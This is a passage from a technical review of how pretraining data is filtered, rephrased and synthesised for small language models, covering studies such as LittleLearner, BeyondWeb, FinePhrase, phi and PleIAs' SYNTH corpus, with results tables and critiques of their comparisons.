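Model builders normally tune the learning rate to their chosen dataset, so candidate datasets should be compared with each at its own best settings. Searching for those settings would multiply the number of trial runs. Wang and colleagues suggest instead training the small model with a learning rate far too low for normal use, which makes the effect of the loss function's curvature negligible. In a test of 23 ways of preparing data, they lowered the rate from the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. The 125-million-parameter model's ranking then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models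 of 1 billion parameters.

The largest models in these experiments had about 1 billion parameters, so the fix is better supported for small models than for the frontier systems that motivated it. But developers of small models may not need it. Li's 10-billion-token run took about 72 hours on one chip, so it is feasible to test a few datasets at full size with several learning rates each.

The finding weakens some older evidence, including results from DCLM's competition, because a narrow win under one fixed training recipe may reflect how well the dataset suits that recipe.

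### Generative Curation

Hand-written rules and fastText classifiers are crude because they have to use little compute. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) instead uses a language model that reads the raw HTML of each page and follows a written specification of useful training data. The model either produces clean training text or discards the page, which replaces both the extraction program and the filters. A developer can change what counts as good data by editing the specification.

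From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, the method produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's.

The evaluation used models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measured their loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. Ordinary loss is averaged per token, so it can't be used to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. Bits per byte allows this comparison because it divides the total loss over a passage by the number of bytes in the text, as described in *One Byte, One Token* (2026), for example. An unaccented English letter takes one byte. A loss of 2.58 per token, the figure for the 1-billion-parameter example in the previous section, equals 3.72 bits per token. If the average token is 4.5 bytes long, that is 0.83 bits per byte.

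Across the three sizes and two suites of tests, models trained on the new data had up to 12.9% lower bits per byte than models trained on either baseline. In the example, a 12.9% cut would raise the typical probability of the correct token from about 1 in 13 to 1 in 9.5.

That effect is surprisingly large. It equals a drop of 0.33 in loss per token, and the Chinchilla formula attributes only 0.354 to the limited size of a 1-billion-parameter model. However, the formula describes loss on a broad mixture of text, and these tests are narrower. Part of the gain may come from training text that more closely resembles the test questions and answers, which would help a model less on other tasks. Each comparison is also between datasets at the same model size, so the results are good evidence that selection improves a small model, but they don't show that a 157-million-parameter model can match one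 with 1 billion.

Running a language model over the entire web would take a great deal of compute, so Liang distilled it by training smaller models to reproduce its decisions. These are a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. They run as a cascade, in which the model that needs the least compute processes every page and the others process only the pages it passes on. The cascade matched the original language model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page.

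The imitation produced better training data than the original, lowering the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger models. This may be because a cascade that needs little compute can cover far more pages and so supply more fresh text. The finished dataset, Atlantic-CC, has 17.1 trillion tokens, more than FineWeb.

*ReScraper* (2026) describes a related system that uses a single 600-million-parameter model, which learned from three teachers to extract and clean pages in one pass. Training on its corpus improved a 2.8-billion-parameter model's results by 3.8%, in relative terms, over the best alternative. In both projects, the curating models were far smaller than the largest model trained on their data, so a small team could plausibly run such a curating model.

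### What a model loses when text is filtered out

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered FineWeb-Edu down to 88 billion tokens that contain only what American children learn up to the fifth grade, at about age eleven, and trained models on them from scratch. Removing everything beyond a set grade level makes it easier to see what a model loses than with most filters, which remove a bit of everything.

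The first of five filters discarded documents in which more than 5% of the words are typically learned after age twelve, according to age-of-acquisition ratings. The second was a fastText classifier, and the third was a stronger classifier that cost 50 times as much to run. Both classifiers were trained on a sample labelled by a language model, because labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with that model would have cost around $46 million. The last two filters removed documents containing algebraic notation or terms typical of higher grades.

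The team used strict filters. On a collection of textbooks and readings with known grade levels, the filters rejected everything above fifth grade but accepted only about 35% of the primary-school material. The primary-school passages they rejected tended to be longer and use harder words. On a second collection, the filters accepted 2.5% of 6,000 advanced passages, but only three of those contained ideas that were out of scope.

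The models had 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. Each had a control with the same design and training recipe, but trained on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the largest filtered model described it as "a cat with two faces", while its control described the thought experiment.

On mathematics problems sorted by school grade, the smallest filtered model beat its control on primary-school problems, while larger filtered models did about as well as their controls. Li, Zeller and colleagues attribute the smallest model's advantage to not using any of its limited capacity on calculus. This is direct evidence that a narrower corpus can make up for a lack of parameters, provided the model is small enough and the tests cover only material in the corpus.

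Outside it, the filtered models did badly and nothing the team tried helped much:

| Attempted remedy | Problems up to grade 5 | Problems above grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters (0.6 to 5 billion) | Large gain | Some gain in grades 6 and 7, almost none in grade 8 |
| Further training on solved problems, then by reward | Clear gain | Small gain, even when the reward stage included advanced problems |
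| Three worked examples in the prompt | Modest gain | None |

Even with 1,024 attempts at each grade 8 problem, the 5-billion-parameter model still solved fewer than half as many as its control. The further training considerably raised the control's scores on advanced problems, which suggests that this training mostly drew out abilities already acquired in pretraining.

The last row of the table is relevant to few-shot tasks. Worked examples made the filtered model's answers shorter and more like the examples, but no more accurate on advanced problems. If grid puzzles behave the same way, three demonstrations will help a model pick out a kind of rule it has practised but won't teach it a new kind. This is only one experiment, and the team notes that learning from examples in the prompt may be weaker at 5 billion parameters than in frontier models. Longer training on advanced mathematics would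 presumably have taught the filtered model to solve these problems eventually, since the control learned that way.

A web filter can remove useful text without anyone noticing. General-purpose cleaning removed nearly all technical documentation from FineWeb, and *LittleLearner* suggests that a short round of fine-tuning may not make up for such a gap.

### Curation against architecture

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest modelled on children's language learning, tests what helps when text is scarce by limiting the number of words in the training corpus. Each system may make ten passes over its corpus, with no limit on computing. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that the most consistent gains in the first round, held in 2023, came from changes to the network's architecture, new training objectives, careful preprocessing of the corpus and searches for better settings. Ordering the material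 from easy to hard produced a significant improvement in only one case.

The strong entries of 2025 mostly changed the training objective. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words and adjusted which words to hide during training. Others combined filling in hidden words with ordinary next-word prediction. Selecting text could do little to help because discarding half of 10 million words leaves very little to train on.

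When text was plentiful, better data helped more than better model recipes in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They chose a typical open model recipe and a typical public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models using different combinations of the two. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about enough to train a 290-million-parameter model on twenty tokens per parameter. At that budget, six years of improvements in data were equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute, and six years of improvements in model recipes to a 3.7-fold increase.

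The tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, the kind of task that educational filters help with most, so the ratio might be smaller on other tasks. The newer corpora also use broader crawls and better extraction, so filtering accounts for only part of the twelvefold gain.

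## Rewriting public text with a language model

A generator model can rewrite a web page in a form that should be easier to learn from, whereas a filter can only keep or discard the page. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2024 paper on "Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training" (WRAP), which reported that rephrasing made pretraining more than three times as fast. Developers of several large models, including Kimi K2 and Qwen-2.5, have since adopted rephrasing.

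### From a blog post to a worked problem

The developer starts with a collection of source documents, sometimes already filtered for quality. A program inserts each document into a prompt with instructions to rewrite it in a particular form, such as encyclopedia-style prose, questions and answers, a tutorial or a table. A language model writes the new version, and simple rules remove failed outputs, such as empty or endlessly repeating text. The developer then trains a model on a mix of the rewritten text and original web pages.

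Here is an invented blog post:

> Many of you asked about my sourdough! I feed the starter twice a day, with water and 50 g of flour each time. I buy the flour in 1.5 kilo bags, so you can work out how often I go to the shop. I hope you'll subscribe!

If the prompt asks for a mathematical word problem with a solution, the generator might write:

> A baker feeds a sourdough starter twice a day, using 50 grams of flour each time. How long does a 1.5-kilogram bag last? Two feedings use 2 × 50 = 100 grams a day. The bag holds 1,500 grams, so it lasts 1,500 ÷ 100 = 15 days.

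The facts about the flour come from the blogger, but the calculation comes from the generator model.

### Why a rewrite might teach more

One possible reason is format. People mostly use language models by asking questions, but Maini and colleagues estimate that less than 3% of web text is conversational. To test format without rewriting, they raised the share of naturally conversational pages in the training text from 3.7% to 50%. Average accuracy rose only from 43.2% to 44.1%, so a conversational format explains little by itself.

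Rewriting can also make text denser. In another of their experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 45.5% accuracy after two passes over 10 billion tokens of good web text. Replacing the second pass with summaries of that text raised accuracy to 46.7%.

Rewriting a text repeats its facts in new words. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed this variation in training to answer questions about those facts. A developer with little good text has to train on it repeatedly anyway, and rephrasing varies the wording each time.

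### Rephrased text needs ordinary text beside it

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. A 7-billion-parameter generator rewrote pages from Common Crawl either as clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers. The researchers measured each model's loss on ordinary English text from other sources.

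At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds original web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text gave no speed-up. In the runs that varied model size, it was projected to do worse than web text for larger models.

A speed-up of this kind can sound larger than it is, because loss falls slowly late in training. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of the mixture matches one trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Under the original Chinchilla coefficients, that fivefold speed-up lowers loss by about 0.10, which a developer could also achieve by making the model about 2.7 times as large. This is a substantial saving in parameters, although the coefficients come from different training text. Kang and colleagues trained on at most 200 billion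 tokens, so their curves beyond that point are extrapolations.

The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, which makes it a weak baseline. Rewriting a messy page as clear prose has some of the same effect as filtering, so the speed-up over filtered datasets such as FineWeb-Edu or DCLM might be much smaller. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* reports that the gains shrink as the source text improves.

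It isn't obvious why the mixture works so much better than either kind of text alone. Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies and found that the rephrased text had a slightly narrower vocabulary, which could explain why it works better when mixed with ordinary text. But raw Common Crawl had the widest vocabulary and the closest match to the test text, and it still did worse than the mixtures.

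### Which rewrites help

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger baseline and compared a dozen prompts under the same conditions. The researchers trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half original text and half rephrased, all from FineWeb pages with high educational ratings. A 1-billion-parameter model did the rephrasing. Each trained model's score is its average over twelve tests.

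| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highly rated FineWeb pages only | 11.8 |
| DCLM only | 13.8 |
| Half Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.1 |
| Half tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half lists of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Half varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Half tables, each with a question | 14.8 |
| Half mathematical word problems | 15.3 |

Every rewrite in the table improved on the FineWeb pages it came from, but the Wikipedia-style version was still worse than the public DCLM dataset. The choice of prompt mattered more than most other decisions. Rewrites that reorganised the content did better than plain paraphrases.

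Some of the gains in the average score are narrow. For the word problems, more than half of the improvement over DCLM came from SQuAD v2, a test in which the model answers questions about a passage. The score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose only from 10.9 to 12.4. Scores on two tests of everyday common sense were lower than with DCLM, which Niklaus and colleagues attribute to the synthetic text. But the original FineWeb pages scored about as low on those tests, so the choice of web text may be the larger cause.

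A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 14.3 when half its text was rephrased as tables, while one with 6.2 billion parameters scored 13.4 on the FineWeb pages alone. The larger model had about twelve times as many parameters, but it was badly undertrained, with only 3.4 training tokens per parameter instead of the usual twenty. When it also trained on tables, it scored 18.6. The result shows that a small model with good data can outscore a larger one when training is short, as the Chinchilla formula would also suggest.

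Rephrasing can produce useful training data from pages that a filter would discard. Replacing half of the highly rated pages with tutorials written from poorly rated ones raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. Tutorials written from good pages raised it to 14.3, so the quality of the source page still matters. Maini and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own data, where accuracy was 48.6% with rewrites of ordinary pages and 49.2% with rewrites of good ones.

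Niklaus and colleagues used these findings to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens in the four forms they had designed: word problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions. Tables scored highest, at 17.2. Much of that further improvement came from switching the generator model to SmolLM2.

### BeyondWeb and the comparison with larger models

Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI make the strongest claims for rephrasing, based on their BeyondWeb dataset. The company sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. BeyondWeb combines many kinds of rewriting, including changes of format, tone and structure.

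An 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb needed 23 billion tokens to match the same model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus, which is a 7.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up was 2.7-fold against the best synthetic part of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. The second figure is more useful to developers who already use good public data.

They also compared models of different sizes, all trained on 180 billion tokens:

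| Training data | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Cosmopedia, textbook-style synthetic text | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-CC, best synthetic part | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 60.8% | 63.7% |

The smaller BeyondWeb model beat the larger models trained on RedPajama and Cosmopedia, and nearly matched the one trained on Nemotron-CC. This is better evidence than the FinePhrase comparison that better data can substitute for parameters, because the larger models were trained on a reasonable 22 tokens per parameter. Rewriting may not explain all of the improvement. BeyondWeb's source pages were selected from DCLM for high quality, so the gain over RedPajama includes the benefit of better selection.

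Variety seems to matter more in longer runs. Maini and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, about fifty times the usual amount for that size. The advantage of a dataset with only question-and-answer rewrites levelled off and then shrank, while BeyondWeb's continued to grow.

These studies differ on whether rephrasing helps small models more than large ones. Kang and colleagues found that a high share of synthetic text worked less well for larger models. In the BeyondWeb and FinePhrase experiments, the gain from rephrasing was about as large for models with 6 or 8 billion parameters as for much smaller ones.

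### How large a generator, and how much synthetic text

The three groups also give different advice on generator size and on the best mixture:

| | Kang and colleagues | Niklaus and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Loss on ordinary text | Twelve tests | Fourteen tests |
| Original text in the mixture | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Highly rated FineWeb pages | Selected RedPajama pages |
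| Generator sizes compared | 3, 8 and 70 billion | 0.27, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 1, 3 and 8 billion |
| Little gain beyond | 8 billion | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Best synthetic share | About 30% | 60% to 80% | Fixed at 50% for these tests |

The disagreement about the best share probably comes mainly from using different measures. Loss on ordinary text measures how well a model predicts ordinary prose, so replacing too much of that prose in training raises the loss. The tests consist largely of questions, which look more like the rewritten text. The 30% figure is also approximate, because the detailed search by Kang and colleagues tested no share between 20% and 50%, although other runs used 33%.

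In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues with their best generator, training on web pages alone gave a test score of 11.8. Making 10% of the data rephrased text raised the score to 15.1, about two-thirds of the way to the peak of 16.8. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning to answer questions in the form the tests use, which shouldn't take billions of tokens.

Differences in the task may explain some of the disagreement about generator size. Niklaus and colleagues found that 1 billion parameters were enough for most of their prompts, but a complicated prompt that required planning before rewriting worked better with 4 billion. Kang and colleagues tested generators in short training runs of 5 billion tokens with at most 20% synthetic text, so their comparison covers a narrower range of mixtures. In their test, prose from the 70-billion-parameter generator was worse training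 data than prose from the 8-billion-parameter one.

An average score can also hide an advantage of large generators. When Niklaus and colleagues used the word-problem prompt, the GSM8K score of their trained models rose with every increase in generator size, from 10.6 to 14.3. The average didn't rise with generators above 1 billion parameters because the SQuAD score fell. A developer who cares mainly about reasoning might therefore want a larger generator than the main finding suggests.

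The choice of model family can matter as much as size. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced better training data than five other families of roughly the same size, by one to two points. Niklaus and colleagues credit the variety of its output. It began 10,000 word problems in 1,897 different ways, while Qwen 3 used only 40 openings. But Gemma 3 used almost as many openings as SmolLM2, and its data was barely better than Qwen 3's. They also mention SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting tasks, which may be a better explanation. Maini and colleagues found smaller differences between families, with four within one percentage point of each other. The best of the four rewriters had the lowest score on general benchmarks.

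### Are the gains just distillation?

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually larger, model so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. If rephrasing works mainly by distillation, the small model's improvement depends on the scale of the generator, and the data is only the means of transfer. The sourdough example shows how this could happen, since the generator did the arithmetic.

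The weak effect of generator size is evidence against the explanation that rewritten text helps mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge. If that were the main reason, a 27-billion-parameter model should write much better training text than a 1-billion-parameter one. The summary experiment is also evidence against it, because summaries can add few new facts, yet those written by an 8-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well as Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and stories that a much larger model wrote from its own knowledge.

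But even a small generator has usually trained on far more text than the models in these experiments, so its rewrites could still transfer some of what it learned. GSM8K scores also rise steadily with generator size, which looks like distillation of mathematical skill.

Saponati (2026), in *building a cognitive core 1*, describes a test at Tufa Labs in which the generator and the model trained on its output each had 0.8 billion parameters. The generator, a Qwen model with its reasoning mode switched off, rewrote an already heavily curated mathematics corpus in three ways. One version added explicit thought processes, another explained the material from first principles, and the third rephrased it for a small learner.

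All three improved on the original corpus. The models trained with them matched the original model's final accuracy with roughly three to six times fewer tokens on GSM8K and about 2.5 times fewer on MATH500, which has harder problems. They also gained more from worked examples in the prompt, even when the examples were chosen at random. Most of the newly solved problems were ones the original model got wrong even under lenient marking, so better answer formatting can't explain the whole gain.

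This is encouraging for few-shot reasoning, though the worked examples in a mathematics prompt mostly show how to set out a solution. In ARC, the examples illustrate an unknown rule that the model has to infer.

The test rules out distillation from a *larger* model, but the generator was still a finished Qwen model that had training the new model lacked. Saponati leaves open how much of the gain comes from distillation.

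In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write pretraining text. They first pretrain the model on a limited collection of real documents. They then search the collection for related pairs, such as a research paper and a program that implements it, and train the model to write the second document when given the first. Finally, they use the model to write new documents from the whole collection, and pretrain a new model on both the real and synthetic text.

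The rewrites are freer than paraphrases. The model turned a forum post that rated coffeehouses in San Diego into an essay about espresso machines and beans, without being prompted to change the subject in this way.

Yang and colleagues compared the method with repeating the real text twenty times. They also trained an "oracle" model with access to far more real text, to see how much fresh documents would have helped. All three models in each comparison trained on the same number of tokens, though the comparison doesn't count the computing needed to generate the synthetic text.

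| | 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct real tokens available | 10 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| Accuracy with repetition | 47.7% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Gain from more real text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |

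The synthetic text provided 42% to 58% of the benefit of more real documents. The only outside help came from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which measured how similar two documents were and wrote none of the text. This is good evidence that synthetic text can help without a teacher model, by drawing out connections that ordinary pretraining misses.

It doesn't show that the larger gains from BeyondWeb or FinePhrase have the same cause. Both projects used finished generators and prompts designed to produce useful formats. Neither tested a generator limited to the same source text, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from distillation.

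The self-taught method is also hard to use with the smallest models. Yang and colleagues warn that a model with too few parameters or too little training text may not write coherently enough to produce useful documents. A developer training a model with a few hundred million parameters would probably still need someone else's model to generate the text.

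## Writing a training corpus from a small set of source texts

A rephrased corpus has roughly the same content as its source pages. Writing a corpus from seeds (words, topics or whole articles) gives a developer closer control over what a small model uses its parameters for, but the corpus can contain only what the seeds and the generator supply.

### Children's stories and Python textbooks

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) investigated why models with around 125 million parameters rarely wrote more than a few coherent words. English itself might be too hard for models that small, or web text might cover too many subjects. To find out, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands.

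The generators produced repetitive stories when given the same request many times, so each prompt included a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words, plus random features such as dialogue or a bad ending. Given the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl whose roof falls on her decorations during a storm.

GPT-4 then graded how well models completed about 50 story openings. A model with fewer than 10 million parameters scored 8.0 out of 10 for consistency and 7.7 for grammar, while the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 scored 6.0 and 6.4. In one prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs, and her mother refuses to get her a dog. A 33-million-parameter model wrote that Lily asked her father for a cat, while a 2.5-million-parameter model wrote that she asked her mother for a dog again.

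The small models could do this because their task was narrow. GPT-2 was trained on all kinds of web text, but the test covered only children's stories, and the grader had helped write the small models' training data. Still, the result suggests that the breadth of web text was a large part of the problem for small models.

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to programming in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens of code that a classifier selected for educational value and under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5. They then fine-tuned it on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions from descriptions, phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems. StarCoder, which is twelve times as large and was trained on 1 trillion tokens,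 solved 33.6%.

The textbooks account for only a small part of phi-1's success. A 350-million-parameter version scored 12.2% on HumanEval after training on unfiltered code, 17.7% after training on filtered code, and 20.1% when the team added the textbooks. Fine-tuning on the exercises raised the score to 45%. Each exercise was a function description followed by the code, as in HumanEval, so some of that gain probably came from training on the test's format.

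In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) shifted their focus to common sense and general knowledge with phi-1.5. They generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text from 20,000 topics and added phi-1's training data, which included 6 billion tokens of real code. They also trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter design on filtered web text and on a mixture of web and synthetic text, which makes this a better test of the data's effect than phi-1.

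| Test score (%) | Filtered web text | Synthetic text | Mixture | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, school and professional subjects | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 45.3 |
| WinoGrande, common sense | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 | 14.6 |
| HumanEval, Python | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 | 12.8 |

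Whether phi-1.5 performs like models five times its size, as the paper claims, depends on the test. Synthetic text greatly improved results in mathematics and programming, and phi-1.5 solved the mathematics problems by writing code. Synthetic text made no difference on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues suspect depends more on memorised knowledge, and the larger Llama 2 scored much higher than phi-1.5 on both HellaSwag and MMLU. The model trained on the mixture scored highest of the three on every test in the table, but it trained on 300 billion tokens and the synthetic one on 150 billion.

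### Cosmopedia and the return to web text

Microsoft kept some details of its generation method secret. Hugging Face attempted an open version with Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral. Analytics India Magazine reported that the prompts drew on samples from public web datasets.

To test Cosmopedia, Hugging Face trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model for six passes over 30 billion tokens, 25 billion of them from the dataset. The model beat the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama on four tests but did worse than phi-1.5, which is smaller and was trained on fewer tokens. The developers thought the model used to generate the text, the choice of topics or the prompts might explain the gap. Hugging Face later trained its SmolLM models on a second version of Cosmopedia combined with FineWeb-Edu and educational Python code.

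Microsoft also went back to using web text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained mostly on synthetic text, along with filtered web pages, books and code. Microsoft had found that models trained only on synthetic text did worse on tests of knowledge and made up more facts. Even with the mixture, more synthetic text seems to have slightly hurt performance on trivia questions. After pretraining, phi-4 scored 0.7 points lower on TriviaQA than its predecessor of the same size, which had used a smaller synthetic share, though it scored 8.9 points higher on MATH.

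Abdin and colleagues consider generated text easier for a model to learn from than text written by people. A person's solution to a mathematics problem may begin with the final answer, because people can go back and edit what they write. A model trained on that solution has to predict the answer before the working. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so its solutions tend to proceed in steps that another model can follow.

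They also found that small errors in a seed could badly damage the documents generated from it. This is a good reason to start with a small set of clean texts, as the French company PleIAs did with its SYNTH corpus.

### SYNTH's seeds and generators

PleIAs first released SYNTH in November 2025 and described it in more detail in *It's All Training*. SYNTH's main source texts are the 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers list as "vital" for an encyclopedia, plus 8,698 on specialised subjects such as law, medicine and chemistry. PleIAs also used 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly recipes, and 130 other documents, some about the models themselves.

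The seeds include every section of the 10,000 most important articles but only the introductions of the other vital articles. The seed text comes to about 80 million tokens, less than 1% of English Wikipedia. The finished corpus has almost 80 billion tokens, in 78 million training examples averaging about 1,000 tokens each.

Having a frontier model write all of this would have been expensive, so PleIAs used Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce about 81,000 samples and fine-tuned smaller models on them. One of these models, based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, writes queries, and another writes reasoning and answers. The company found that prompting one large model, even with varied instructions, produced a narrow range of phrasings.

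### From a paragraph to a training example

Suppose the seed is a paragraph from the Wikipedia article on tides. A program first draws a value for each of six settings:

| Setting | Possible values | Example draw |
|---|---|---|
| Type of query | Information retrieval, problem-solving, analytical, comparative, predictive, integrative | Problem-solving |
| Complexity | Simple, moderate, complex | Simple |
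| User | Expert, professional, informal reader | Informal reader |
| Result | Positive (80%), negative (10%), absurd (5%), ambiguous (5%) | Negative |
| Language | English and several others, mostly European | English |
| Style | Direct, indirect, oral | Indirect |

The query model reads the paragraph and these settings and might write, "High tide was at noon, so I suppose I'm stuck here with my boat until noon tomorrow." PleIAs calls this back-translation because the process starts with the source of the answer and works backwards to a question.

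A search program then finds the most similar paragraph elsewhere in the seeds, perhaps one about the Moon's orbit. The reasoning model receives the query and both paragraphs, and writes a reasoning trace in a compressed notation. An invented trace in this style might read:

> User assumes one high tide a day → most coasts have two ● → 24 h 50 min ÷ 2 = 12 h 25 min → next high tide ≈ 00:25. Which coast? ○

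The filled circle marks a claim as certain and the open one marks a doubt. The answer would correct the user and add that a few coasts have only one high tide a day. The training example contains the query, trace and answer but not the two paragraphs, so the small model has to learn the facts to predict the text. According to *SYNTH* (2025), PleIAs' announcement of the first release, discarding bad traces generally improved the trained models even though it left less data.

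One-fifth of the queries have a negative, absurd or ambiguous result, and the right response to them is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Without these queries, every query would have a confident answer in the seed text, and a model trained on the corpus would learn to answer everything.

Another part of the pipeline teaches the model to answer from up to ten supplied passages and cite them. For arithmetic, a program changes the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates and recalculates the solutions. The pipeline also covers multiple-choice questions, conversations, editing tasks and creative writing under odd constraints, such as avoiding the letter "e". None of the listed tasks resembles an ARC puzzle. PleIAs left out code because it would have delayed the release.

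### Models trained on SYNTH

PleIAs trained three ordinary models, with 56 million, 321 million and 594 million parameters, on between 158 and 200 billion tokens. The smallest is called Monad and the others Baguettotron. A fourth model, trained on 50 billion tokens, is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parameters. It uses about 1 billion parameters per token but has 13 billion in total, so it needs far more memory than a small model.

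On average, the larger SYNTH models came within 4.7 points of Qwen3-0.6B on 22 multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on eight sets of open-ended questions. Qwen3-0.6B trained on about 36 trillion tokens, over 200 times as many as the 594-million-parameter SYNTH model. Monad has about a fifth as many parameters as Gemma-3-270M and a sixth as many as SmolLM2-360M, but had a higher multiple-choice average than both.

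These scores are low, though. The 594-million-parameter model averaged 42.2% on the multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 25%. The outside models also differ in architecture and later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

### Is the controlled comparison fair?

To isolate that effect, PleIAs trained two more models with the same 594-million-parameter design, tokenizer and number of training steps. One used FineWiki, a cleaned copy of English Wikipedia, and the other used FinePDFs-Edu, a collection of educational PDFs. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers after pretraining, so the team briefly trained both on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions, which added about 0.2% to their training compute.

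| Training data | Approximate passes over the data | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWiki | 17 | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| FinePDFs-Edu | 1.2 | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | 2 | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| SYNTH without reasoning traces | More than 2 | 41.8% | 22.0% |

SYNTH led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended questions. But the multiple-choice result is weak evidence of how much the other two models had learned, because they scored no better than guessing. A model can have useful knowledge and still fail to pick the right letter if it has trained on few multiple-choice questions.

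A standard way around this problem is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options, rather than have it write an answer. Abdin and colleagues did this for several tests of phi-4 after pretraining, because they considered tests that demand a particular answer format uninformative at that stage. PleIAs instead had each model write an answer and then extracted the letter.

The lead on open-ended questions is better evidence because another language model judged the content of the answers. But the web-trained models had seen very few questions, while almost everything in SYNTH is a question or task with a response. PleIAs presents this as an advantage because SYNTH teaches knowledge and format in one stage. That is convenient for developers, but a fairer test of knowledge would first train the web-trained models on several billion tokens of instruction data.

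The two baselines are also weak. One repeats Wikipedia seventeen times, though repetition adds little after about four passes, and PleIAs did not train a matching model on FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or Nemotron-CC. The comparison matches training steps but leaves out the compute spent generating SYNTH. A small model probably does learn more per token from SYNTH than from these baselines, but the true advantage may be much smaller than 16 points. In the phi-1.5 experiment, which used more standard tests, synthetic text beat filtered web text by about 7 points on MMLU.

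### What the reasoning traces add

The last row of the table comes from a model trained on SYNTH with the traces removed. The team kept the total number of tokens the same, so this model presumably saw each query and answer more often.

Removing the traces hardly affected the multiple-choice score but lowered the open-ended score by 2.3 points. Most of the drop came from two tests. Scores fell from 42.6% to 33.5% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and from 45% to 35% on questions about nuclear science. Recall of facts stayed about the same on average. On ConflictQA, a test of reasoning from a supplied text, the model did 3.9 points better without traces. PleIAs ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

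The experiment suggests that most of SYNTH's advantage at this size comes from its queries and answers, even though PleIAs emphasizes explicit reasoning. The reasoning traces might matter more for multi-step mathematics, which these tests did not focus on.

### Facts inside and outside the seeds

A corpus built from selected articles should teach the facts in those articles well. To test this, PleIAs asked models about 500 subjects from those articles. A DeepSeek model split each response into claims and checked them against Wikipedia, marking each as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

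| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Supported, excluding inconclusive claims | Supported, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monad | 56 million | 180 billion | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360 million | 4 trillion | 61.8% | 26.6% |
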